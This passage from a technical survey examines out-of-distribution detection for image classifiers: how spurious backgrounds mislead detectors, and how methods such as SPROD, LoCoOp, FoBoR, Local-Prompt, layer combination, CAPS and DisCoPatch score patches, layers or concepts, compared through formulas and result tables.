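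Changing the score helped much less on spurious images than on non-spurious ones. On Waterbirds at $r = 0.7$, replacing the maximum softmax probability with the Mahalanobis distance cut FPR95 from 47.5% to 0.8% on non-spurious images, but only from 74.7% to 69.4% on spurious images.

Ming, Yin and Li also prove that confidence can come entirely from the environment. In their model there are two classes, the features follow normal distributions, and the classifier is linear. They show that some direction $\mathbf{p}$ in the environmental features can predict the class equally well in every training environment, so a method that looks for stable features may keep it. Now take an OOD image whose object features are orthogonal to the direction that separates the classes. The object then adds nothing to the classifier's decision, and the probability of the first class is

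$$\sigma\!\left(2\beta\,\mathbf{p}^\top z_e + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ measures the strength of the shortcut and $\eta$ is the first class's share of the training data. With equal classes, $\beta = 1$ and $\mathbf{p}^\top z_e = 2$, the classifier is 98% confident. The theorem proves that such images exist within the model, but not that they are common.

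### Backgrounds cause both misses and false alarms

The same detector can mistake an unknown object for ID because its background is familiar, and a known object for OOD because its background is unfamiliar.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first describes the object, with +1 for a basket and −1 for a plant pot. The second describes the background, with +2 for a kitchen and −2 for a garden. If 90% of training baskets are in kitchens and 90% of pots are in gardens, the average basket is at (1, 1.6) and the average pot is at (−1, −1.6). The detector measures the distance to the nearer average. An empty kitchen at (0, 2) is 1.08 from the average basket, while a basket in a garden at (1, −2) is 2.04 from the average pot, so any threshold that accepts this basket also accepts the empty kitchen.

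*A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection Under Style Shifts* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) tested ten existing detectors on 12 pairs of datasets. The datasets in each pair had the same kinds of ID and OOD content but differed in style, which here includes background, lighting and equipment. The detectors' average AUROCs ranged from 72.6% to 83.2% on test images in the main training style and from 57.6% to 63.9% on images in the other style.

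In one pair of datasets, healthy brain scans were ID and scans with tumours were OOD. The main set showed the skull around the brain and the shifted set didn't. The AUROC of one detector, RD4AD, fell from 98.6% on the main set to 43.7% on the shifted set, which is worse than chance. Mirzaei and colleagues suggest that a detector may learn to treat the skull as a sign of a normal scan.

These AUROCs compare shifted ID images only with shifted OOD images. If the new style had lowered every score equally, AUROC would have stayed the same, even though a threshold set on the original images would have caused many false alarms. The results therefore show that style changes make ID and OOD images harder to tell apart by score, but the results could understate how many false alarms would occur in use.

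### Giving unusual backgrounds their own prototypes

*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem with SPROD, a method that works on the embeddings of an existing network. SPROD first scales the embeddings to the same length and averages them within each class to get one prototype per class. It then assigns every training image to the nearest prototype and splits each class by these assignments. Baskets assigned to the pot prototype, for example, form a separate group with its own prototype. Finally, it moves each image to the nearest group within its true class and recalculates the averages. An image's detection score is its distance to the nearest prototype.

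In the kitchen example, the baskets in gardens become a group with a prototype at (1, −2). Their distance falls from 2.04 to 0, while the empty kitchen's distance is 1, so a threshold can now separate the garden baskets from the empty kitchen. This works only because some training baskets were in gardens. A basket on a snowfield would still be far from every prototype if no training image showed snow.

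Zohrabi and colleagues tested SPROD and 11 other scores on five datasets whose OOD images share spurious features with the ID images. UrbanCars pairs two types of car with particular backgrounds and objects. Animals MetaCoCo has 24 known animals and two held out, all photographed in similar settings. Spurious ImageNet has pictures of only a misleading cue, such as a bird feeder without the bird. The table gives AUROC for four of the scores on a ResNet-50.

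| Dataset | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.3% | 90.2% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| Celebrity portraits | 46.0% | 57.8% | 54.5% | 61.6% |
| UrbanCars | 38.5% | 91.8% | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| Animals MetaCoCo | 79.7% | 62.9% | 79.7% | 82.1% |
| Spurious ImageNet | 83.1% | 58.4% | 77.4% | 85.3% |
| Average | 61.9% | 72.2% | 80.3% | 85.0% |

SPROD had the highest AUROC on every dataset, but the runner-up was often close. On Spurious ImageNet, a gradient-based score reached 85.2%. SPROD's main advantage is that it did well on every dataset, while each of the other scores did badly on at least one. On UrbanCars, the maximum softmax probability did worse than chance because it tended to be higher for OOD images than for ID images.

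When Zohrabi and colleagues raised the correlation in Waterbirds from 50% to 90%, detection generally worsened, especially for scores based on the classifier's output, but SPROD stayed fairly stable. Fine-tuning the network on Waterbirds also tended to worsen detection, particularly for scores based on embeddings. When they kept SPROD's prototypes but converted the distances into softmax probabilities, performance dropped sharply on the two-class datasets. Much of SPROD's advantage over output-based scores may therefore come from using distances rather than the extra prototypes.

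### Training on images with the object damaged

Instead of adjusting the score, Regmi (2026), in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, trains the classifier to be uncertain when only the background is intact. The method, ASCOOD, makes artificial OOD images by damaging the object in training photographs. It calculates how the logit of the correct class, $z_c$, changes with each pixel, and adds a large multiple of this gradient to the image:

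$$x' = x + \alpha\, \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}.$$

The gradient is usually largest on the object, so the object becomes unrecognisable while most of the background stays intact. In datasets with strong spurious correlations, ASCOOD can set the smaller gradients to zero to preserve more of the background. It then trains the classifier to label the original images correctly and to give all classes equal probability on the damaged ones. It also rescales each embedding to a fixed mean and standard deviation, which limits overconfidence.

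Adding the gradient raises the logit of the correct class. Regmi argues that this makes the damaged image a harder and more useful example, since the classifier would otherwise be confident about it. On two sets of closely related classes, cars and aircraft, adding the gradient gave AUROCs of 91.9% and 89.8%. Subtracting it gave 86.3% and 83.6%, and shuffling the important pixels gave 85.4% and 83.9%. Rescaling the embeddings added only 1 to 2 points.

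On Waterbirds, ASCOOD reached an AUROC of 97.5% on spurious OOD images, compared with 77.2% for the maximum softmax probability. The best competitor, which trained on an outside collection of OOD images, reached 92.6%. On the celebrity portraits, ASCOOD reached 86.5%, the maximum softmax probability 82.5% and the best competitor 85.4%. Classification accuracy on Waterbirds hardly changed. Regmi describes FPR95 under the reversed convention, so AUROC is safer to compare across papers.

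Even AUROC is hard to compare between papers, because the networks differ. On spurious OOD images from Waterbirds, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 82.7% in Ming, Yin and Li's experiments, 90.2% in Zohrabi and colleagues' and 73.8% in Regmi's. Regmi fine-tuned the network on Waterbirds, which may explain part of the gap between the last two results. In an earlier version of Regmi's paper, *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (2024), the Mahalanobis distance reached 90.7% on non-spurious images, so the weakness was specific to familiar backgrounds.

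The method relies on the gradient to find the object. If the classifier bases its answer on water, the largest gradients may lie on the water, and the method would damage the background and preserve the bird. The Waterbirds results suggest that this didn't happen often enough to make the method fail on that dataset.

### What removing style features can discard

If a collection of images comes with labels for style, a detector can drop the parts of the embedding that vary with it. Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking*, do this with a method called Stylist. It groups the training images into environments, such as forests and mountains, and gives each feature $i$ of the embedding the score

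$$\text{score}_i = \mathbb{E}_{a \ne b}\big[\,W(f_i(a), f_i(b))\,\big],$$

where $f_i(a)$ is the distribution of the feature's values in environment $a$, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must shift to match another. The method then removes the features with the highest scores.

Stylist helped most where the spurious correlation was strong. On a synthetic dataset in which 95% of the objects followed the correlation, removing 70% of a ResNet-18's features raised the AUROC of a nearest-neighbour score from 79.8% to 85.1%. With CLIP's features, the AUROC rose only from 94.5% to 94.9%. The largest gain in the main comparison, on satellite images, was from 41.9% to 49.9%, which is still no better than guessing.

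Stylist assumes that style varies more between environments than content does. If smooth metal is common in kitchen photographs but rare in garden photographs, Stylist could treat a feature for smooth metal as style and remove it, even though the detector needs that feature to tell a bucket from a basket. The same could happen to a feature for woven surfaces if most of the baskets came from one environment.

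Smeu and colleagues tested whether Stylist removes the right features by joining two embeddings of each image, one of the object alone and one of the background alone. The 40% of features that Stylist ranked as most style-related all came from the background. But this test separated object from background in advance, whereas a feature in an ordinary embedding may encode both, so removing it would also lose information about the object. They also found that 5% of the features in ordinary embeddings were almost enough to identify the style, but they didn't show how much information about the object those features contained.

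### Would patch scores be better or worse?

Ming, Yin and Li; Zohrabi and colleagues; Regmi; and Smeu and colleagues all score an embedding or logits of the whole image. Their results show that backgrounds mislead detectors, but they don't show that patches are always worse than whole images. A patch on a bird excludes most of the water around it, which could help. But a detector that uses only the best-matching patch could accept a photo of an empty lake because one patch of water matches "waterbird", and a detector that uses only the worst-matching patch could reject a known bird because of one unfamiliar patch of scenery.

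Mirzaei and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between local and whole-image scores. RD4AD normally scores an image by its largest local anomaly, while MSAD, another detector they tested, uses an embedding of the whole image. When the style changed, the two detectors' average AUROC fell by almost the same amount, from 78.3% to 57.6% for RD4AD and from 81.6% to 60.8% for MSAD. But the detectors also differ in their networks and training, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

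A controlled comparison would use one network and one scoring formula for both region sizes. It would place known and unknown objects on both familiar and new backgrounds, and set each threshold on known objects with familiar backgrounds. It would then count false alarms on known objects with new backgrounds separately from misses on unknown objects with familiar ones. Waterbirds may be too easy for this comparison, since MCM reaches an AUROC of 98.4% there with a single embedding of the whole image.

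The comparison should also include a version that gives the network the full photograph but ignores the scores of background patches. If errors persist in that version, the background must be affecting the object's own patch vectors through attention. If the errors disappear only when the background is also removed from the input, choosing better patches to score won't be enough.

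## What has been tried between one patch and the whole image?

Few of the methods between these two extremes score a region of intermediate size. Some use patches only in training and still score each photograph with MCM or GL-MCM. Others combine several layers of the network or split the whole-image embedding into concepts, neither of which shrinks the region scored. When such a method beats a whole-image score, region size may explain little of the improvement.

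### Training against the background

CoOp, the prompt-training method mentioned earlier, moves the text vector for "basket" towards the embeddings of the training images of baskets. If those baskets stand in kitchens, the vector can also move towards kitchens, and an empty kitchen then scores too high to be detected as OOD. *LoCoOp* tries to prevent this by using background patches from the training images as stand-ins for OOD images.

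For each patch of a training image, LoCoOp ranks the class names by their similarity to the patch. If the image's true class isn't among the top $K$, the patch counts as background. LoCoOp then trains the prompt to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CoOp}} - \lambda\,\overline{H(p_j)},$$

where $p_j$ is the list of class probabilities for background patch $j$, $H$ is entropy, the bar is an average over the background patches and $\lambda$ is a weight. Raising the entropy makes a patch of kitchen wall match "basket" no better than any other class name. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, $K$ is 200 and $\lambda$ is 0.25. Only the prompt changes, and training takes about 1.4 times as long as for CoOp.

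The table gives FPR95 followed by AUROC on ImageNet, with 16 training images per class. GL-MCM here weights the global and local scores equally, so its figures differ slightly from those in an earlier section.

| Training | Scored with MCM | Scored with GL-MCM |
|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 36.83% / 91.93% | 30.67% / 91.82% |
| LoCoOp | 33.98% / 92.69% | 28.66% / 93.52% |

Training against the background lowered FPR95 by 2 to 3 points, less than the switch to GL-MCM described earlier. Most of the FPR95 difference between LoCoOp under GL-MCM and CoOp under MCM therefore comes from the score rather than the training. The training mattered more for AUROC.

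LoCoOp can work with a very rough division into object and background. At $K = 980$, only about one patch per image counts as background, and LoCoOp still clearly beats CoOp. Detection does suffer at $K = 0$, where every patch counts as background, including those on the object. Selecting patches by the probability of the true class instead of its rank gave almost the same FPR95 (28.65%), but selecting them by entropy raised it to 36.38%.

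### Weighting the background and correcting the foreground

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background*, add two refinements to LoCoOp in a method called FoBoR. One gives background patches different weights. A lawn often appears behind dogs and an aeroplane rarely does, so a classifier is more likely to rely on the lawn, and FoBoR aims to suppress it more strongly. The weight of background patch $i$ is

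$$w_i = \sigma(\eta\, p\, r_i),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $p$ is the probability that the model gives the true class, $r_i$ measures the attention between the patch and the class token, and $\eta$ is 5.

As written, this formula may hardly distinguish between patches. If the attention values of 100 background patches sum to 1, the average $r_i$ is 0.01. Even with $p = 1$, an average patch has a weight of 0.51, and a patch with ten times the average attention has 0.62. FoBoR would then mostly halve the penalty on the background. Comparing it with a version that uses one constant weight for all patches would show whether the differences matter. Attention within one image is also an indirect measure of how often a background accompanies a class across the training set.

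The other refinement deals with parts that several classes share. A husky's ears look like a wolf's, so a patch on the ear is poor evidence for "husky". FoBoR finds the two classes most similar to the true one, selects the three foreground patches that match them best, and trains the prompt so that its predictions for those patches are uncertain. This could reduce misses on unknown animals with similar ears. However, FoBoR identifies shared parts only by comparing known classes. If no other known class has a handle like a basket's, FoBoR has no basis for treating the handle as ambiguous, and a bucket's handle can still raise its score for "basket".

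Li and colleagues tested the refinements separately on their own runs of LoCoOp, using GL-MCM. The table gives FPR95 followed by AUROC.

| Version | 1 image per class | 16 images per class |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoOp | 35.45% / 90.98% | 30.60% / 92.73% |
| With background weights | 34.11% / 91.80% | 28.07% / 93.02% |
| With foreground correction | 34.83% / 91.08% | 30.07% / 92.88% |
| With both | 33.84% / 92.20% | 28.16% / 93.22% |

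Most of the gain comes from the background weights. Even that gain is uncertain, because the LoCoOp rerun that FoBoR improves on was weaker than the original, which had a reported FPR95 of 33.52% with one image per class and 28.66% with 16. FoBoR brings the rerun roughly to those original figures. On Mambo, a stronger method of the same kind, FoBoR lowered FPR95 from 27.12% to 26.02%, but the standard deviations between training runs were 1.47 and 0.75 points.

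The foreground correction should help most with unknown classes that resemble known ones. On three near-OOD sets, adding FoBoR to three methods lowered average FPR95 by 0.4 to 2.0 points and raised AUROC by less than 0.4.

### Shrinking the background's features

LoCoOp and FoBoR leave CLIP's image network unchanged. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead fine-tune an entire convolutional classifier. They apply its final layer to each position in the last feature map. If the true class gets a probability below a small threshold (1% for ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes), the position counts as background. Its vector $\mathbf{z}_j$ then incurs a penalty of

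$$\max(\lVert \mathbf{z}_j \rVert - \mu,\, 0),$$

so training shortens background vectors until their length is at most $\mu$, which is 3 for ImageNet-100. An ordinary classification loss keeps the network accurate.

The penalty affects the whole-image score because the network averages its $n$ positions, and an average can't be longer than the average length of its vectors:

$$\Big\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \mathbf{z}_j \Big\rVert \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \lVert \mathbf{z}_j \rVert.$$

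If every position in a photograph of a forest has a vector of length 3 or less, the photograph's embedding also has length 3 or less, which limits every logit. Background that used to raise the score of an unknown scene can no longer do so.

The detector may wrongly reject small known objects. Suppose 5 of 49 positions show a basket and have vectors of length 20 in the same direction, while the other 44 vectors are close to zero. The average then has a length of only about 2, so the detector could reject an ordinary basket because it is far from the camera. Results broken down by object size would show how often this happens.

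On ImageNet-100, fine-tuning lowered the average FPR95 of the energy score from 59.85% to 33.36%. For ReAct, which caps unusually large features before computing the energy, the average fell from 44.06% to 31.83%. Some of the improvement could come from the extra training itself, but the penalty probably accounts for much of it, because the benefit was small when the probability threshold was so strict that few positions counted as background.

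### Can background stand in for OOD data?

All three methods assume that background patches resemble the images a detector should reject. Results on individual test sets can test this assumption, and the table shows FPR95 on each set before and after adding the background training. The LoCoOp and FoBoR rows use CLIP with GL-MCM, and the last row uses a ResNet-50 with ReAct.

| Change | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
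|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp to LoCoOp, 16 images per class | 14.60% → 16.05% | 28.48% → 23.44% | 36.49% → 32.87% | 43.13% → 42.28% |
| LoCoOp to FoBoR, 1 image per class | 22.74% → 27.85% | 29.61% → 25.29% | 38.04% → 34.31% | 51.42% → 47.93% |
| LoCoOp to FoBoR, 16 images per class | 20.33% → 18.77% | 23.80% → 20.58% | 33.48% → 29.97% | 44.77% → 43.33% |
| Shrinking background features | 30.60% → 34.62% | 47.55% → 25.93% | 47.21% → 36.80% | 50.89% → 29.98% |

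Detection always improved on the scenes of SUN and Places but got worse on the plants of iNaturalist in three of the four rows. Ye and colleagues note that SUN and Places contain scenery like that behind the objects in ImageNet-100. A close-up of a plant shows an object, which may be why background patches are a poorer substitute for it.

Background patches are an even poorer substitute for an object like a bucket, which has to be told apart from a basket. Both can stand in the same kitchen, so training the detector to reject the kitchen wall teaches it nothing about the difference between smooth and woven sides. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) reports results on two near-OOD sets that support this. On NINCO, LoCoOp's FPR95 was 80.04%, compared with 79.69% for untrained MCM. On SSB-hard, whose classes closely resemble ImageNet's, LoCoOp's was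 89.48% and MCM's was 90.47%. Background training evidently reduces misses much more on familiar scenery than on unfamiliar objects.

The assumption fails outright when the surroundings define the class. For a scene classifier, the sand, sea and sky make a photograph a beach, so none of them can stand in for OOD data. LoCoOp's ranking rule offers some protection, because a patch of sand probably has "beach" among its best matches and would count as foreground.

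But the same rule is most likely to miss the backgrounds most closely tied to a class. If most ducks in CLIP's training data were on water, CLIP may rank "duck" among the top 200 of 1,000 names for a patch of water. LoCoOp would then not treat the patch as background, although the water could make a boat on a lake look familiar. FoBoR's weights don't help, because they apply only to patches already classed as background.

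The background can be useful evidence even for ordinary objects. With 16 images per class, LoCoOp's classification accuracy on ImageNet was 71.7%, against 72.1% for CoOp. The LoCoOp paper suggests that grass helps to identify dogs, and that suppressing it removes this clue. The loss in accuracy is small, and with one image per class LoCoOp was slightly more accurate than CoOp. The loss could be larger for classes that are hard to recognise outside their usual setting.

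### Separate prompts for local features

Some methods train the detector to use local evidence as well as the whole image. MODE (2023) did this without text. It used attention to match regions across pairs of training images, so that the regions showing the object stood out, and then compared images both by region and as a whole.

LoCoOp uses the same text vectors for whole images and patches, although a description that fits a whole basket may not fit a patch of its weave. Local-Prompt, Zeng and colleagues' method whose scoring rule appeared earlier, uses a fixed prompt such as "a photo of a basket" for the whole image and learns a second vector for each class to match against patches. It also learns 300 negative prompts.

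Local-Prompt makes its training examples by cutting random crops from each training photograph and using CLIP to compare each crop with the name of the true class. It uses the crops most similar to the name as positive examples and the least similar as negative ones. CLIP processes each crop as a separate image, so a crop of a kitchen wall carries no information from a basket beside it.

Training then matches the best patches of a positive crop more closely to the local prompt for its class, and the patches of a negative crop more closely to the negative prompts. Another loss term keeps the negative prompts different from one another. In a photograph of a pirate ship, separate negative prompts responded to the sky, the sea and the beach.

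The table gives FPR95 followed by AUROC on ImageNet. The last row uses LoCoOp's trained prompts for the whole image and Local-Prompt's for the patches.

| Method | 4 images per class | 16 images per class |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoOp | 31.46% / 92.68% | 28.66% / 93.52% |
| Local-Prompt | 27.66% / 93.53% | 28.27% / 93.58% |
| Both | 26.29% / 94.03% | 24.52% / 94.48% |

With four images per class, Local-Prompt's FPR95 is 3.8 points lower than LoCoOp's in Zeng and colleagues' rerun. The original LoCoOp paper reported 29.61% for the same setting, which would halve the gap. With 16 images, the two methods perform almost equally. Combining them works better than using either alone, so the whole-image and local prompts seem to capture partly different information.

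The crops contributed little of this. In a separate series of tests with four images per class, Local-Prompt's FPR95 was 28.77% with random cropping and 28.97% with unaltered images. Removing both the loss for negative examples and the term that keeps negative prompts different raised it to 30.85%. Learning what doesn't belong to the known classes therefore seems to matter more than the size of the training regions.

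Local-Prompt looks most promising for near-OOD detection. On the two small groups of similar ImageNet classes mentioned earlier, its average FPR95 was 5.05%, compared with 8.75% for MCM and 9.55% for GL-MCM. LoCoOp had 11.60%, but that comparison may be unfair because, with only 10 or 20 known classes, LoCoOp's usual cut-off of $K = 200$ would leave no patch as background.

One of Zeng and colleagues' examples is an icebreaker, which resembles the known class "ocean liner" apart from the machinery on its deck. The whole-image method missed it and Local-Prompt detected it. But an iceberg floats beside the ship, so Local-Prompt may have relied on the surroundings rather than the machinery.

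Negative descriptions can also work without local features. NegLabel compares the whole-image embedding with the ID class names and a large collection of other words. It needs no training images and has an FPR95 of 25.40% on the same benchmark. Meza De la Jara and colleagues list 17.51% for CSP, another whole-image method based on a pool of extra text labels, which is better than any of the patch-based ImageNet results above. A patch-based method that adds negative prompts should therefore be compared with a whole-image method that also uses them.

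### Combining the network's layers

Earlier layers can keep detail that the last layer drops, as the chest X-ray experiments with pasted squares and pacemakers suggested. In CLIP, Meza De la Jara and colleagues found words for colours and textures matching best in layers 2 to 5 of 12, and words for objects in layers 9 to 12. They therefore apply MCM to the class token at several layers and average the scores:

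$$S(x; C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{\ell \in C} S^{(\ell)}_{\text{MCM}}(x),$$

where $C$ is a set of layers that always includes the last. To compare an early class token with class names, they pass it through the projection that CLIP normally uses after the last layer. No part of the network needs training.

The class token can draw on every patch from the first layer onwards, so each layer gives another description of the whole image rather than a smaller region. On its own, an early layer usually detects OOD images worse than the last one. An earlier layer alone was often better in the X-ray experiments, but those experiments used distances between images. MCM needs vectors that match text, and CLIP's training matches only the final output to text.

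The method chooses the layers without OOD examples. It computes the combined score for a collection of unlabelled ID images, sorts the scores into the bins of a histogram, and calculates

$$H(C) = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b,$$

where $p_b$ is the share of images in bin $b$. It then selects the set with the lowest entropy, meaning the one whose ID scores are most concentrated. With 12 layers and at most five in a set, there are 562 possibilities, and the search takes about 50 seconds.

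Concentrated ID scores help detection only if OOD images score differently. A score that gave every image the same value would have the lowest possible entropy but detect nothing. In the paper's tests, sets with lower entropy tended to have lower FPR95, which gives the rule some empirical support. Randomly chosen sets did about as well on average, but their results varied much more.

The table shows FPR95 on ImageNet for MCM before and after combining layers. The patches in ViT-B/32 are twice as wide as those in ViT-B/16.

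| OOD set | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.67% → 15.98% | 33.85% → 12.02% |
| SUN | 37.41% → 45.58% | 40.99% → 28.98% |
| Places | 43.67% → 35.71% | 46.71% → 35.69% |
| Textures | 57.34% → 25.51% | 60.90% → 39.36% |
| Average | 42.27% → 30.70% | 45.61% → 29.01% |

The network with the coarser grid improved more, which suggests that the gain doesn't come from fine spatial detail. The large improvement on Textures fits the idea that early layers describe surfaces. Meza De la Jara and colleagues write that the largest reductions are on SUN and Places, but in their table the largest are on Textures and iNaturalist, and results on SUN got worse with ViT-B/16.

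Combining layers also improved detection of near-OOD images, whose classes resemble the known ones. AUROC rose from 73.5% to 81.0% on NINCO and from 62.7% to 70.4% on SSB-hard. GL-MCM, which instead adds the score of the most familiar patch, reached 76.0% and 66.1%. For these images, scoring the whole image at several depths helped more than adding a patch score.

The benefit varies widely by model and score. With the larger ViT-L/14, combining layers lowered FPR95 only from 37.16% to 37.09%. On ViT-B/16, it improved FPR95 by 11.6 points for MCM but by only 0.6 points for the energy score. The best layers also depend on the ID data. Only four sets of layers ranked among the 50 best for both ImageNet and Pascal-VOC, so a user would have to repeat the search for each new task.

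### Dividing the embedding into concepts

A detector can divide an embedding by content instead of the image by position. *When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical images with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each embedding as a weighted sum of a few of them. Each direction ideally represents one recognisable concept, such as a particular landmark in the bowel.

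Their method, CAPS, averages the dictionary weights over the training images of each class and takes the 20 directions with the highest averages. It adds these directions together and scales the result to length 1 to get a concept vector $\mathbf{v}_c$ for class $c$. For a new image, CAPS finds the predicted class, adds a multiple of that class's concept vector to the final class token, and measures how much the class's logit rises, with a large rise indicating an OOD image.

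The logic depends on normalisation, which rescales the class token before the classifier uses it. Suppose, for simplicity, that normalisation scales every vector to length 1 and the "basket" logit is the first coordinate. A typical basket has the class token (10, 0) and a logit of 1. Adding the basket concept, (1, 0), leaves the logit at 1 because normalisation allows no higher value. A bucket that the classifier labels "basket" has the class token (6, 8), and adding the same concept raises its logit from 0.60 to 0.66.

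For a real vision transformer and a small addition of size $\beta$, the change is approximately

$$\Delta \ell_c \approx \frac{\beta}{\sigma}\left[\mathbf{w}_c \cdot \mathbf{v}_c - \frac{(\hat{\mathbf{h}} \cdot \mathbf{v}_c)(\mathbf{w}_c \cdot \hat{\mathbf{h}})}{d}\right],$$

leaving out a term that depends only on average coordinates. Here $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is the normalised class token, $d$ is its number of coordinates, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation before normalisation and $\mathbf{w}_c$ is the classifier's weight vector. The product $\mathbf{w}_c \cdot \hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is essentially the logit itself. CAPS therefore combines the logit, the match with the class's concepts and the size of the embedding. A comparison with the match alone would show how much the perturbation adds.

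The table gives AUROC for CAPS and three whole-image scores. The known and unknown classes in each dataset are different anatomical sites, tissues or diseases.

| Images | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis | ViM | CAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy (Kvasir-v2) | 51.0% | 84.1% | 82.6% | 79.6% |
| Retinal scans | 51.8% | 90.2% | 89.8% | 93.7% |
| Tissue slides | 92.2% | 93.5% | 93.6% | 95.3% |

CAPS did best on the two datasets with more than 50,000 training images. On the endoscopy dataset, which had 2,400, it did worse than ViM and the Mahalanobis distance, even though the autoencoder was first trained on a much larger endoscopy collection. Its results there also varied more with the number of concepts and the size of the addition. Chhetri and colleagues attribute this to poorly learned concepts.

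They also showed a clinical expert groups of images that strongly activated the same concept, each with one OOD image added, without saying which image was the outlier. The expert named features the other images shared, such as the opening at the exit of the stomach, and picked out the OOD image that lacked them. The researchers had chosen OOD images that received a confident label but barely activated the concept. The exercise therefore shows that such images exist and that the concepts make sense to a doctor, but it doesn't show how common such images are among misses.

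Patch scores, which divide an image by position, can show where a smooth panel is, but a patch's vector may mix the panel with the handle above it. Concept scores divide the image by content instead. They can detect that a basket lacks its weave, so they should catch some images that ordinary logits miss. They can't show where the weave is missing or recover a detail that the class token never received. They also don't record which object each concept belongs to, so a woven mat under a smooth bucket might hide the bucket's lack of weave.

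### Judging many crops from one image together

Caetano, Viviers and colleagues (2025), in *DisCoPatch*, divide the image by position but look for evidence that appears in many regions. DisCoPatch takes 64 random crops of 64 × 64 pixels from a 256 × 256 image. Each covers about 6% of the image, and many overlap. A small convolutional network scores each crop, and the image's score is the average.

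The crops affect one another through batch normalisation, a standard operation that rescales each feature using the mean $\mu_B$ and standard deviation $\sigma_B$ of the current batch:

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu_B}{\sigma_B} + \beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Networks normally replace $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$ with stored averages after training. DisCoPatch keeps using the current batch, which consists of crops from one image, so every crop's score depends on the others.

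The training needs neither class labels nor OOD images. A second network reconstructs real crops and generates artificial ones, and the detector learns to tell both kinds of output from real crops. Reconstructions tend to be blurry, while generated crops often have too much fine detail, so the detector learns to recognize both too little detail and too much.

Caetano and colleagues varied both the normalisation and the number of crops. The table gives AUROC with ImageNet as ID.

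| Version | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 crops, each normalised alone | 92.8% | 93.7% | 86.2% |
| 4 crops normalised together | 90.3% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| 64 crops normalised together | 95.1% | 96.6% | 97.2% |
| 512 crops normalised together | 95.3% | 96.8% | 97.4% |

Sharing statistics between crops helped most on corrupted images, where blur, noise or fog usually affects the whole picture. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a weak change over many patches was easiest to detect by pooling them. (The paper's abstract gives 95.5% for corrupted images, but its tables give 97.2%.) The design is poorly suited to a local shift, such as a small smooth panel, because the panel affects only the crops that overlap it and averaging dilutes their scores.

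Taking the whole batch from one image also prevents a serious testing error. In a trial with complete images, the near-OOD AUROC was 64.9% for single images and 100% for batches of 256. Each batch held only ID or only OOD images, so the other images in a batch revealed which kind each image was. The batches were similarly revealing in the automated researcher's GL-MCM experiments. A deployed detector couldn't sort its images this way, but it can always take several crops from one image.

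The high near-OOD result still needs explaining, because the detector never learns what the classes are. It may be recognising how the image files were processed. Caetano and colleagues used a copy of ImageNet stored at 256 × 256 pixels and took the near-OOD and far-OOD sets from OpenOOD's files. If software had shrunk or compressed the two groups differently, a detector so sensitive to blur might separate them without detecting any unknown object. Processing all the original files in the same way would test this.

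DisCoPatch also counts every corrupted image as OOD. Under the opposite convention, which treats a blurry photograph of a basket as ID, the 97.2% would indicate false alarms.

The following table compares what each method divides and what it needs.

| Method | Region or feature unit | Extra data | Training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoOp | Background patches, used in training | A few labelled ID images per class | Prompts | Little help with unknown objects |
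| FoBoR | Weighted background patches and ambiguous foreground patches | A few labelled ID images per class | Prompts | Small gain over LoCoOp's original results |
| Shrinking background features | Positions in the last feature map | None beyond the ID training set | Whole network | May reject small known objects |
| Local-Prompt | Crops in training, best patches in scoring | A few labelled ID images per class | Local prompts | Almost level with LoCoOp at 16 images per class |
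| Combining layers | Whole-image class token at up to five layers | Unlabelled ID images | None | Gain varies with network and score |
| CAPS | Concepts in the final class token | Large ID training set | Classifier and autoencoder | Weaker with few images, and gives no location |
| DisCoPatch | 64 crops from one image | Unlabelled ID images | Separate detector | Flags harmless changes and dilutes local ones |

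## Does dividing an object into named parts work better?

A part such as a handle or a wing covers several patches and has a recognisable role in the object, so it is an obvious unit to score. Liu, Chang and colleagues built a detector called CoOD on this idea. With plain CLIP, it beat all 14 existing scores they compared it with on ImageNet and on the CUB bird dataset. But their tests suggest that dividing the object into parts accounts for only a small share of the improvement.

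### Parts that a network learns for itself

Detectors based on parts existed before CoOD, and several developed from part-prototype networks, which are classifiers designed to explain their answers. The first such network, ProtoPNet, learns vectors called prototypes, each intended to represent a part of an object, and classifies a bird by how well regions of the photograph match them. A bird that matches no known beak, wing or tail ought to be easy to reject. An early example of this approach, *Toward Scalable and Unified Example-based Explanation and Outlier Detection* (2020), detects outliers using an image's highest similarities to the prototypes.

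A classifier can have prototypes and still be confident about unknown objects. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023) predicts that most part-prototype networks will be overconfident on OOD images, because softmax probabilities can stay high far from the training data. It suggests that ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes as a decision tree, may be worse. If ProtoTree finds none of its prototypes in a photograph, it still reaches the leftmost leaf and gives the answer stored there.

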